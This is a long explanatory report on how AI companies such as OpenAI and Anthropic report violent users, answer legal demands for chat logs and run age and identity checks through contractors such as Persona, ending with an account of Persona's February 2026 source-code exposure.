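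How well any threshold works also depends on the people applying it. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. A team with a backlog may not read an imminent threat in time.

### Should the law require companies to report threats?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate, and Bill C-34 has since brought the question before Parliament. Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." Some advocates of a duty to report argue that a company with commercial interests should not decide alone when a user is dangerous enough to report to the police.

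People can object to companies deciding alone without supporting a duty to report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* criticises American companies making safety decisions that no Canadian regulator can examine. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, disclosure of safety procedures and independent enforcement. But it warns against putting reporting first, because this would raise privacy concerns under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and neglect the design of the chatbots. Taylor Owen, the centre's founding director, told Osman that companies already monitor people's conversations, but that the public doesn't know how or on what terms.

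In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, argues against requiring companies to report threats. He expects that companies under such a duty would report ambiguous messages to avoid liability. People use chatbots to write crime novels, play games and vent about their lives, so violent language is common in their conversations. Police would have to work out which reports mattered, and since real attackers are rare, most of the extra reports would probably concern harmless people. Diab also expects users to change what they say, or stop confiding in chatbots, if they think anything they type could lead to a police report.

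Michael Geist, an internet law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to treating a private chat like a public post. Canada's earlier Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, which lapsed in 2025, was written for social media, where a harmful post can reach a large audience. The bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimises children. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist argues that extending the law to chatbots would mean removing or bypassing these protections. A prompt has no audience, and Geist sees little difference between typing something to a chatbot and putting it in a search query, text message or email.

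Owen's observation weakens part of this argument, because OpenAI scans conversations whether or not the law requires it. A legal duty would still turn a practice that a company can narrow or abandon into a requirement, and would extend it to providers that now monitor less. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, fears that a government with the power to demand such information will keep finding new reasons to use it.

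#### The comparison with child-abuse reporting, banks and doctors

Supporters of a reporting duty can point out that the law already requires other private bodies to report what they find. But under each of those existing duties, the reporter has to judge something different from what the proposed duty would require.

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to OpenAI, the center reviews the reports and passes them to the police. Such images are themselves illegal, and hash matching can recognise copies of known ones, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. A violent message, by contrast, may be lawful, and its importance depends on whether the writer means it.

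OpenAI made 126,597 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, while its referrals over violence in the third quarter came to a little over two a day. Several reports can concern one user, and the two subjects are not equally common, so the gap can't be used to predict how many reports a duty to report threats would produce. But if the volume came anywhere near that of child-abuse reports, an intermediary would need a large staff to handle it.

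Banks in Canada report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, which decides what to give the police. The banks know who their customers are, can see their account history and report payments that someone has made or attempted. An AI company usually has less reliable information about identity and must interpret words. A similar intermediary could still be worth creating for AI companies. Some commentators have proposed a digital safety commission, staffed by professional threat assessors, to receive and filter the companies' reports. Diab concedes that this could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable, but objects that the commission would still rely on constant scanning of private conversations and would judge fragments without the context of the user's life.

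Doctors have to report suspected child abuse, but they can examine the child and ask questions. Diab notes that even health professionals struggle to assess threats of violence, although they may know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. An OpenAI reviewer has only the chat and perhaps some earlier ones.

This lack of context is Diab's best argument, but it also supports the case for reporting. Police in Tumbler Ridge knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises, and officers had once seized firearms from her home, though the lawful owner petitioned to have them returned. OpenAI knew about the violent messages. Neither had both pieces of information, and a report would have put them together. But the police already knew a good deal, and one more warning might not have changed what they did.

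The two accounts of OpenAI's decision also call for different remedies. If O'Leary is right, reviewers applied the threshold and found the case did not meet it, so a legal duty with the same threshold would have changed nothing. Only a lower threshold would have produced a report, and it would bring the over-reporting that Diab fears. If the province is right, the staff closest to the case wanted to call the police and executives stopped them. The law could then take the final decision away from executives without lowering the threshold.

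Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who supports regulating chatbots, told Osman that any legal threshold would have to be very narrow. A bill from the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner would have a judge decide whether anyone may access a user's personal information, a check that voluntary referrals lack. Geist, who thinks OpenAI's high threshold "sounds quite reasonable", would start by requiring companies to disclose their policies and how they enforce them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also wants disclosure. Disclosure would not expose any user's conversations, and it would provide the evidence needed to decide whether a duty to report would do more good than harm.

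### Legal demands from governments

Under its published rules for government agencies, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic has a similar policy. It may reject requests that are too broad or vague, and it tells users about requests for their data, with some exceptions.

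The data an agency can get depends on the type of request. A non-content request asks for account details such as a name or email address, and in the US a subpoena can be enough. A content request asks for the conversations themselves, and Anthropic gives a search warrant as an example. In an emergency request, an agency asks for data without a court order, and the company decides whether the danger justifies disclosure. A preservation request asks a company to keep an account's data while the agency seeks permission to see it.

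The table combines the figures for late 2025, from the half-yearly report by OpenAI, with those for early 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests more than doubled from 309 in one half-year to 794 in the next. Part of the increase may reflect a growing number of users, and the totals are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of them. In late 2025, OpenAI turned over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, which came with a court order, but only one of the ten emergency requests, which agencies made without one.

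Police now seem to learn what someone wrote to ChatGPT more often through OpenAI's voluntary referrals than through government demands. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases in three months of 2026, while governments sent 146 demands for content in the previous six months. The comparison is rough, because one demand can cover several accounts and OpenAI has not said how much of a conversation it includes in a referral. Public debate about police access often centres on warrants, but most of these cases may be reaching the police without one.

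The companies can also refuse a government that does not use the right procedure. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI would not share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had already given Van Rootselaar's second account to the police. By suing, the province gained another way to seek the records, since parties to a US lawsuit can ask a court to order the other side to produce relevant evidence.

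### The New York Times case

The best-known demand for ChatGPT conversations came in a civil lawsuit. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. One question was how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles, and users' conversations were evidence of this. The newspaper and other publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting that evidence.

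On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most developer traffic. If a user deleted a chat about an illness that summer, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI had to keep a copy indefinitely. The company stored these copies separately and said only a small legal and security team could open them.

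OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. One ChatGPT user tried to intervene in the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the description, reasoning that she had told a private company to retain certain data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit. The order did not give the government the conversations, but it removed a protection from a very large number of people who were not parties to the case, most of whom had no practical way to object.

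In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement ending OpenAI's general duty under the order to keep newly deleted data, effective 26 September. The company returned to its normal deletion schedule but kept the conversations it had already saved under the order for the case.

A second dispute was over how many conversations OpenAI had to give the publishers. They had asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. She confirmed the order in December, and Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike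 people whose calls the government wiretaps.

The courts limited the exposure. The publishers received a small fraction of OpenAI's logs, without account names, and a protective order restricts what they can do with them. The text of a conversation can still identify its author. The conversations they received all predate the preservation order, and OpenAI normally stores conversations, so most of them would probably have been available without the order.

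Courts consider whether evidence is relevant and whether producing it is proportionate, and a company's reason for storing it is rarely decisive. Even if a provider promises to use a flagged conversation only for safety, a court could still order the provider to produce it in a copyright, divorce or employment case. The longer a provider keeps conversations for safety, the more time there is for such an order. A court could also order Anthropic to produce a flagged chat's safety scores after the company has deleted the text that might explain them.

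Deletion protects a user only if it happens before someone demands the record. The preservation order did not cover API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

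## How do identity and age checks work, and what do they collect?

An identity check can help a company recognise a banned user who comes back, which OpenAI failed to do with Jesse Van Rootselaar. An age check only needs to establish whether the user is old enough, but it can involve the same documents and contractors.

### Checking a document against a face

A bartender who asks for ID makes two judgements: that the card is genuine, and that the photo on it shows the customer. If both are right, the date of birth on the card is the customer's. Online checks rely on the same reasoning, as Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical review for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explain. But software has to make both judgements through a camera that the user controls. A full check usually goes as follows:

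1. The user photographs or films the document. Software reads the printed details, and sometimes a bar code or chip.
2. The software tests whether the document is genuine, for example by looking for holograms and very fine printing. It may also compare the details with official or commercial records.
3. The user takes a live selfie or video. The liveness check looks for signs that a real person is present, and may ask for particular facial expressions.
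4. The software makes one face template from the selfie and another from the photo on the document.
5. It calculates how similar the two templates are. If the score is high enough, it treats the faces as the same person's.
6. The contractor sends the result to the AI company, sometimes with details from the document such as a date of birth.

Governments designed holograms for officials who can tilt the card, and Rescorla and colleagues found little independent evidence of how well software detects them remotely. Comparing the card with the photo in the issuer's own files would avoid this problem, but some jurisdictions don't let private companies do this. Raising the pass mark for the similarity score in step 5 stops more lookalikes but also rejects more genuine users whose appearance has changed since the photo.

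People can try to cheat a facial check by holding a picture or a screen up to the camera, or by using software to replace the camera's feed. One person got past a facial age check on Discord, a messaging platform, by showing it a video game character whose expression they could control. Replacing the feed is harder on a phone, because phone makers restrict what software can do more tightly than PC makers. This may be why Anthropic now tells users to have a phone ready for identity verification. An earlier version of its instructions also allowed a computer with a webcam, and Anthropic gives no reason for the change.

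A photo of a driving licence reveals far more information than most checks need. US licences that meet the federal REAL ID standard must show the holder's sex and home address, and California's also show height, weight, eye colour and whether the holder is an organ donor. The selfie adds a recent picture, which makes it harder for the user to deny having used the service.

### Estimating age from a face or from behaviour

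Facial age estimation uses a selfie instead of an identity document. A model calculates the user's most likely age or the probability that they are over a threshold. The main attraction, according to Yoti's *Age assurance the facts* (2025), is that people can prove their age without giving a name or date of birth. Yoti, a British company that sells these checks, says it passes on only whether someone is over or under a certain age.

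The estimate is least reliable close to the age limit, because people just under 18 look much the same as people just over it. Services therefore add a buffer. A site for over-18s might accept a selfie alone only from people who appear to be at least 25, and ask everyone else for stronger proof. A 45-year-old will probably pass with a selfie, but a 19-year-old may have to provide a document as well, so the method reduces data collection most for people who are clearly over the limit.

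A check that doesn't ask for a name is not necessarily anonymous, because whoever runs it has a picture of the user's face, which commercial face search services may be able to match to a name. Rescorla and colleagues also point out that age estimates vary from one image to the next, so a user near the age limit can put on glasses or change their hairstyle and try again. To prevent this, the checker would have to keep records of people who failed, and those people are more likely to be children.

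Predicting age from behaviour requires a history of activity. A new account has little, so the service has to decide what to assume in the meantime. YouTube treats people who say they are adults as adults until their behaviour suggests otherwise. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it has incomplete information.

Behavioural prediction also gives a company a reason to keep old records, since they help it estimate age. Rescorla and colleagues could not establish whether companies now keep more detailed profiles, or keep them for longer, because the companies have published too little about the data they use.

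### ChatGPT's age check

OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026 that it was rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU to follow within weeks. The signals it listed were the account's age, the hours when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. On its current help page, OpenAI also mentions the general topics a user talks about, so the prediction draws partly on what people say. OpenAI does not explain there how it derives these topics or how much each signal counts.

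If the model classifies an adult as possibly under 18, OpenAI emails the user and displays a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can ignore both and keep the teen version, or restore the adult version by verifying their age with Persona through the account settings. In January, OpenAI said users could appeal with a selfie. According to the current help page, Persona may ask for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and users in Italy may need both. Users who cannot take a selfie can use an ID.

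The photo of the ID must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but users may cover the document number before uploading it. This is sensible data minimisation, because the number is irrelevant to age.

OpenAI says that it receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but never the ID or selfie. To unlock the adult version for an adult, OpenAI would only need confirmation that the user is at least 18. A teenager's date of birth is more useful, because OpenAI can move the account to the adult version when the user turns 18. OpenAI already asks users for a date of birth, so the extra exposure is modest, but the check gives it a date that has been compared with a document.

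OpenAI promises that Persona will delete the ID or selfie within seven days, but it doesn't mention face templates or specify when the seven days begin for a user who fails the check or gives up halfway.

OpenAI does not run age prediction on verified accounts, so people who dislike having their habits continuously analysed can stop it by submitting a face scan or a document once. They can also object by email, but OpenAI does not promise to stop the prediction if they do. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticises OpenAI for promoting the appeal as "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it a biometric check.

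### Age prediction at Google, Character.AI and other companies

Other large services were using similar methods when Rescorla and colleagues reviewed them in January 2026. Google estimated age from signals including people's searches and the YouTube videos they watched. It applied the estimate across its products, so someone's YouTube viewing could help determine whether Gemini filtered its answers. Google can make this connection because one account covers both services, but people are unlikely to expect a video they watch to affect a chatbot. Google also turned off personalised advertising for accounts it thought belonged to minors.

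Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters, combined login information and activity on the platform with "some signals from third parties" to identify likely minors, who then had to verify their age before using mature features. Meta examined profile information and the content people interacted with to decide whom to place in restricted teen accounts on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok looked at profile images and mentions of upcoming birthdays, among other signals.

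Several services used prediction to decide whom to ask for stronger proof. Reddit sent users who seemed too young to an outside verification company. Roblox, a gaming platform, already required an age check before people could chat, and planned to make users repeat it if their behaviour didn't fit the age they had given. On services like these, most people may never be asked for proof, but the company has to analyse everyone's activity to decide whom to ask.

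### Claude's age checks

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so an adult it mistakes for a teenager can lose their whole account, not just some features. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*.

Yoti runs the check that these users can take to recover their accounts. *Anthropic Introduces Age Checks and ID Verification for Claude* (Elad, 2026) lists three ways to pass it: a selfie-based age estimate, a scan of a passport or driving licence, or an over-18 credential from Yoti's own app. An adult who clearly looks older than 18 may therefore recover their account without showing a document.

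Apple or Google can also supply a user's age. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the information with developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, someone the store has marked as under 18 cannot sign in to the Claude mobile app. Anthropic receives very little data this way, but it also cannot correct a wrong age. An adult whose parent entered the wrong birth year when setting up a family account may need that parent's help to fix it.

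### Claude's identity check

Anthropic introduced identity verification for Claude in April 2026. The vendor Persona matches the user's selfie to a physical ID and runs a liveness check, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses digital IDs, even the mobile driving licences that some US states issue.

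Refusing digital licences makes sense when a check relies on photos, because a photo of a phone screen doesn't capture the licence's cryptographic signature. The signature is much harder to forge than a hologram, but checking it requires a direct connection to the user's digital wallet. Supporting that connection could also reduce what some checks collect, since certain digital licences can confirm that their holder is over 18 without revealing anything else.

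Anthropic says it does not copy the ID images to its own systems, but its staff can open them on Persona's platform. This gives Anthropic more access to Claude users' IDs than OpenAI says it has to the documents from ChatGPT's age check.

Anthropic described the data more fully in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. As quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the policy covers an image of the document, the information on it (including the ID number), a photo or video of the user and the result of the check. It also covers "facial geometry templates", which Anthropic acknowledges some jurisdictions may treat as biometric data. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max).

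#### Who has to verify?

Anthropic has given differing accounts of when it checks users' identities. In April, a spokesperson told *Business Insider* that the check applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June, spokesperson Michael Aciman said it was for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). On its help page, Anthropic gives broader grounds, saying that a verification prompt may appear when people use "certain capabilities", as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons.

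Both spokespeople's explanations involve suspicion, but a routine check doesn't have to. Anthropic has not said what percentage of users will face a routine check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

Using identity verification as an appeal also creates a problem for people Anthropic flags by mistake. If a classifier misreads a novelist's questions about poison, Anthropic may ask the novelist for a passport. The passport can show that the novelist is a real person Anthropic hasn't already banned, but not that the questions were harmless.

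Anthropic's help page also does not specify which capabilities trigger a check, how long Persona keeps the images and templates, or what happens to a user who declines. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, consumers can refuse, but a flagged user who refuses would presumably lose the chance to appeal this way.

In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic said that Persona had to delete the data in line with retention limits Anthropic had set, though it did not give the limits. By November 2026, Anthropic had removed this sentence. It had also replaced Persona's name with "fraud prevention partners" in the passages on how the data may be used and shared. That phrase could cover more than one company, though Anthropic still named Persona as the holder of the images. The retention limits may still exist, but users have less in writing to hold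 Anthropic to.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, expects Anthropic's identity check for Claude users to reduce attacks and deter hackers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also lists "Easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits for Anthropic. For users, this tracking is much of the surveillance cost. Forrester adds that some people may move to services that don't require ID, or run a model on their own computer.

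#### The nationality problem

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had lifted the controls by 30 June.

Gizmodo dates the new privacy policy's publication to 8 June, four days before this order, which suggests the policy was not a response to it. The order still shows how a government could come to rely on identity data that a company collected to prevent abuse. With verified nationalities on file, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans and shut out everyone else at once.

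### Checks that unlock models and features

OpenAI looked for a way to keep sanctioned people off its services without slowing sign-ups. Asking everyone for a government ID "seemed excessive", according to a case study by Persona, so OpenAI chose to screen users against sanctions lists. It has since added ID checks for some models and features.

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API in April 2025. It said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, and that verification would let it keep offering advanced models to the rest. At that time, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and may have their access blocked if they attempt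 more. To enforce this rule, OpenAI or its contractor must keep some record of who has already verified, but the page gives no retention period.

Depending on the product, OpenAI may verify the business, a person or both. A business provides its legal name, address and details of its activities, and may have to supply a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may check these against public registers and run "compliance or risk screening". A person provides a physical ID and, if asked, a selfie. The image of the ID must be unaltered and uncropped, so the option to cover the document number appears to apply only to age checks. Advertisers need only business verification.

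#### Access to cybersecurity tools

OpenAI sets more conditions for people who want help with sensitive security work. Someone testing their employer's network and someone attacking it may ask identical questions, so OpenAI's standard safeguards block some legitimate requests. In February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity verification, and it later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Blue tier members get fewer refusals from certain models. Red tier members also get fewer refusals from the stronger Astra model and can get access to specialised cybersecurity models.

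An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Persona then runs a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks, the kind that banks perform on new clients. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The security key protects a verified account from someone who has stolen its password. When a user registers a new key, OpenAI also collects signed information that identifies the key's model.

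A passport check lets OpenAI know whom to hold responsible and makes it harder for someone who abuses the tools to apply again under another name. It can't show whether an applicant defends networks or attacks them. Checking these applicants is a narrower use of identity data than checking people who only want ordinary conversation, and the applicants get access to the tools in return.

Applicants may have to submit their ID more than once. Users who lose access because they turned off the required security settings must verify again. OpenAI also removed some Blue members' access after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reverify and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

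OpenAI can assess an enterprise as an organisation, so its employees may not have to show their own documents. A freelance security researcher has no employer to vouch for them and has to go through the individual check with Persona. Big businesses also got better terms than individuals on conversation retention.

For business verification, Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. It also tells the person acting for the organisation to have a physical ID and a phone ready for a possible selfie. Employees may therefore have to give a contractor their own passport to obtain a service for their employer. The July policy changes cover only consumer accounts, so it is unclear whether the section on verification data applies to these employees.

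### People without the right documents

About 9% of American adults did not have a valid driving licence in a 2023 survey cited by Rescorla and colleagues. Some of them will have a passport or another accepted card. The people without licences were disproportionately non-white, poorer or aged 18 to 29. Young adults are therefore among the least likely to have the document they need, even though they are the group most likely to need one after a face estimate.

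Other people have a document that the company won't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired IDs and temporary paper ones, so a person waiting for a replacement licence may fail the check. OpenAI's identity verification also accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its supported list. Software may fail to match someone with a visible facial difference to their ID photo, and some people refuse to provide a facial image for religious reasons.

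The consequences of failing a check, or being unable to complete it, vary. An adult without an ID can usually keep using ChatGPT in its teen version, and in some countries a selfie may be enough to leave it. Claude's age check also has a selfie option, but Anthropic's identity check requires a document. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions when it asks for a government ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services at all. A person who fails verification for an API organisation or for Daybreak keeps the access they already had, but OpenAI won't override the result or provide details of the decision, so they may never learn why they failed.

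The table lists the main checks. The details for OpenAI and Anthropic come mostly from their help pages in late 2026, and those for Google and Character.AI from Rescorla and colleagues in January 2026. "Not given" means these sources do not contain the information.

| Measure | Data taken | What the AI company sees | Stated retention | If the user refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age prediction | Account age, hours and patterns of use, general topics, stated age | The data and the resulting estimate | Not given | Can object by email; verifying age ends the prediction |
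| ChatGPT age check (Persona) | Live selfie, government ID or both | Whether the user is over 18; date of birth or age estimate | ID or selfie deleted within 7 days; no period given for the result | Teen version stays on; deactivation where the check is compulsory, as for some users in Italy |
| Claude age check (Yoti) | Selfie, document scan or Yoti credential | At least the result | Not given | Account stays restricted |
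| Claude app-store age check | Age information from Apple or Google | That the store lists the user as under 18 | Not given | No access through the mobile app |
| Claude identity check (Persona) | ID and its details, photo or video, face template | The result; staff can open the images through Persona | Not given | Not given; users who fail can retry or contact Anthropic |
| Anthropic business verification | Business name, address and registration number; representative's ID and possibly selfie | Staff can open the ID images through Persona | Not given | Not given; users who fail can retry or contact Anthropic |
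| OpenAI organisation verification | Business records, a person's ID and possibly selfie, or both | Not given | Not given | Existing access continues |
| OpenAI Daybreak, individual access | Government ID, know-your-customer checks, device signals, model of security key | Model of security key; otherwise not given | Not given | Standard access continues |
| Google age estimation | Signals including search and YouTube history | The data and the resulting estimate | Not given | Restrictions for minors apply, including filters in Gemini |
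| Character.AI age assurance | Login details, activity, signals from third parties | The data and the resulting estimate | Not given | No mature content or features until the user verifies |

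## Who holds the identity data, and what has gone wrong?

When a ChatGPT user photographs a driving licence to prove their age, the photo goes to Persona. Persona uses other companies' cloud services, and its business customers decide how long it keeps the data it collects. If a check goes wrong, the user may also send a copy of the licence to a support desk, which another company may run.

### From the user to the subcontractors

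The AI company decides whom to check and what to ask for, then sends the user to Persona, whose software collects the ID and selfie. According to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, the firm acts mainly as a processor, handling the images on its customer's behalf. It stores them in the US or the EU, as the customer chooses. Persona says that its checks are largely automated and that people review them only if the customer arranges it.

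Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB as contractors that may process biometric data for age checks. Persona also lists Anthropic as a subcontractor for "Data Extraction and Analysis", for customers whose chosen services require it. Some Claude users send their passports to Persona, and Anthropic may in turn help Persona process data about other companies' users.

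The business that orders an identity check can usually see the documents people submit. Anthropic has this access, but OpenAI says it does not for ChatGPT's age check. Both use the same contractor, so the difference probably reflects what each company wanted more than what the technology allows.

A user who wants the images deleted may have to ask more than one company. Persona's *Can I delete my data?* tells people to start with the business that asked them to verify, because that business usually decides what happens to the data. Persona also takes requests through its own website and passes them on where necessary. It warns that some records may still have to be kept for legal or regulatory reasons.

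Responsibility for a failure is also divided. Anthropic is the controller of its users' verification data, so it still bears responsibility if Persona makes a mistake. Persona has to secure the data it holds and follow Anthropic's instructions. But a user whose passport leaks may not know which firm lost it, and the firms may disagree, as Discord and its support contractor did in 2025.

### How many records are at risk?

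By default, Persona deletes personal data, including face scans, as soon as a check produces a result. Customers can tell it to keep some data longer to detect or investigate fraud. The AI company therefore sets the retention period, up to Persona's maximum.

In *the watchers, pt. 2*, Celeste (2026), a security researcher who had just written critically about Persona, published emails in which its chief executive, Rick Song, gave some of these retention periods. Song said that no customer may keep data for more than three years and that OpenAI's limit was one year. For sensitive uses such as age checks, he said, Persona schedules deletion immediately after the check. OpenAI's promise to ChatGPT users of deletion within seven days is consistent with Song's answer but less strict.

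The three-year cap also appears in terms that a user quoted in *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Under those terms, Persona destroys face-scan data when the check is complete or within three years of the person's "last interaction with Persona", depending on the customer's instructions. If that phrase is read literally, a later check for a different company could restart the three years. The quoted clause covers scans of facial geometry and does not mention the photo of the ID.

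Anthropic gives no retention period for its identity checks, so Song's cap is the closest Claude users have to an outer limit. They can't tell from it whether Persona will keep their passport photo for a day or three years.

Simple arithmetic gives the number of records a thief could take. If a company runs a steady number of checks and each one creates a record, then:

records at risk = checks per day × days kept

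The formula applies once the service has run for at least as long as the retention period. The table uses an invented volume of 10,000 checks a day to compare retention periods that Persona and several of its customers have stated.

| Data and source of the figure | Period | Records at risk |
|---|---|---|
| ID or selfie from ChatGPT's age check (OpenAI) | Up to 7 days | 70,000 |
| Cash App customers' biometric data held by Persona (Cash App) | 14 days | 140,000 |
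| OpenAI's limit, apart from age checks (Song) | 1 year | 3.65 million |
| Facial data from Amazon's identity checks (Amazon) | Up to 2 years | 7.3 million |
| Persona's maximum for any customer (Song) | 3 years | About 11 million |

Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* gives the payment service's figure and adds that Cash App also keeps such data under its own privacy notice. Amazon's *About Facial Data* gives the two-year figure and names Persona as one of the firms that may collect the data. The same contractor can therefore keep one person's facial data for two weeks and another's for years, depending on which business each person dealt with.

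A shorter retention period limits the damage from a breach. Cutting retention from a year to a week reduces the number of records at risk by 98%, even if security doesn't improve. The shorter period doesn't by itself make a breach less likely, though a smaller store may attract fewer thieves. The records also differ in value. A face template, a photo of a passport and a note that someone is over 18 each count as one record in the formula, but a thief can do very little with the note.

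### One contractor for several AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Roblox all use Persona. So do Reddit, according to Persona's *FAQ* for Reddit users, and Character.AI, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Someone who verifies with ChatGPT, appeals a flag on Claude and wants to chat on Roblox may send images of their face to Persona three times. A user who leaves one AI company because of its identity checks may find that the next one also uses Persona.

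Persona says that only the organisation that requested verification data can access it, so OpenAI should not be able to look up a passport that someone submitted to Anthropic. This separation depends on Persona's access controls. An intruder who got into one customer's account would see only that customer's records, but one who controlled the shared systems might reach several customers' records.

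Suppose three companies each run 10,000 checks a day and keep the data for a year. If each uses a different contractor, a break-in at one contractor exposes 3.65 million records. If all three share a contractor and the intruder reaches everything, a break-in exposes almost 11 million. But three contractors also give thieves three targets, so if security is equally good everywhere, sharing makes breaches rarer and larger, and the average number of records exposed over time is the same.

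However, a shared contractor is unlikely to be exactly as secure as an in-house system. A specialist can spend more on security than a company that checks IDs as a sideline, and Persona lists several outside certifications of its security and privacy practices. But a store of faces and passports from many well-known services is a more valuable target for attackers. These points don't settle whether an AI company should use a shared contractor, but both make it more important that the contractor keep as little data as possible.

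It is also unclear whether Persona uses one customer's data to protect another. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page allowed Persona to use verification data to improve its "ability to prevent fraud", while Persona says that it does not use personal data to train AI models. Fraud prevention could mean recognising a forged passport that has already been used elsewhere. This would help stop fraudsters, but an identity check on Claude would then affect what happened to someone on another service. Neither company says what limits apply to Persona's use of the data for this purpose.

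### The Persona exposure of February 2026

L33tz writes in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that Celeste and two other researchers, known as MDLcsgo and DziurwaF, set out to find a way around Discord's age checks while Discord was trying out Persona. On 16 February 2026, they announced that they had found 2,456 readable source files from Persona's software on the open internet.

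The files were on a test site called onyx, under a web domain that Persona had set up for US government work. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had left source maps switched on while testing new servers. Web developers normally compress their code before publishing it, which makes it hard for people to read, and a source map reverses the compression. Anyone who found the site could therefore read the code much as its developers had written it.

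The code covered 269 kinds of check. They included comparing a selfie with pictures of politicians, looking for a Social Security number in death records, querying phone companies and searching for news reports that link a person to subjects such as terrorism or espionage ("adverse media"). The software could also prepare reports of suspicious transactions for financial-crime agencies in the US and Canada. People who thought they were proving their age to a chat app learned that the firm checking them also sold these far more intrusive tools.

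Persona replied that customers choose among these tools, since banks need checks that a chat app doesn't, and that the same code contains all the options. It told Malwarebytes, for *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), that no customer uses all 269. It also said that its public documentation already described the features and that visitors' browsers download the same code in compressed form.

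Harris says the test site held no customer data, passwords or keys, and that Persona took it down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the post. Celeste's list of independently verified findings contains code and server records but no users' documents. The incident therefore looks like an exposure of software, not a leak of passports.

It was still a lapse by a firm whose business is protecting passports. Celeste argued that a government security assessment should have caught it. Song replied that the assessors had examined different servers, and Celeste accepted that this made the mistake less serious. Harris admits that Persona had no clear rule about source maps on test sites and no automated scan for them. The company has since banned public source maps everywhere and begun deploying software to block them.

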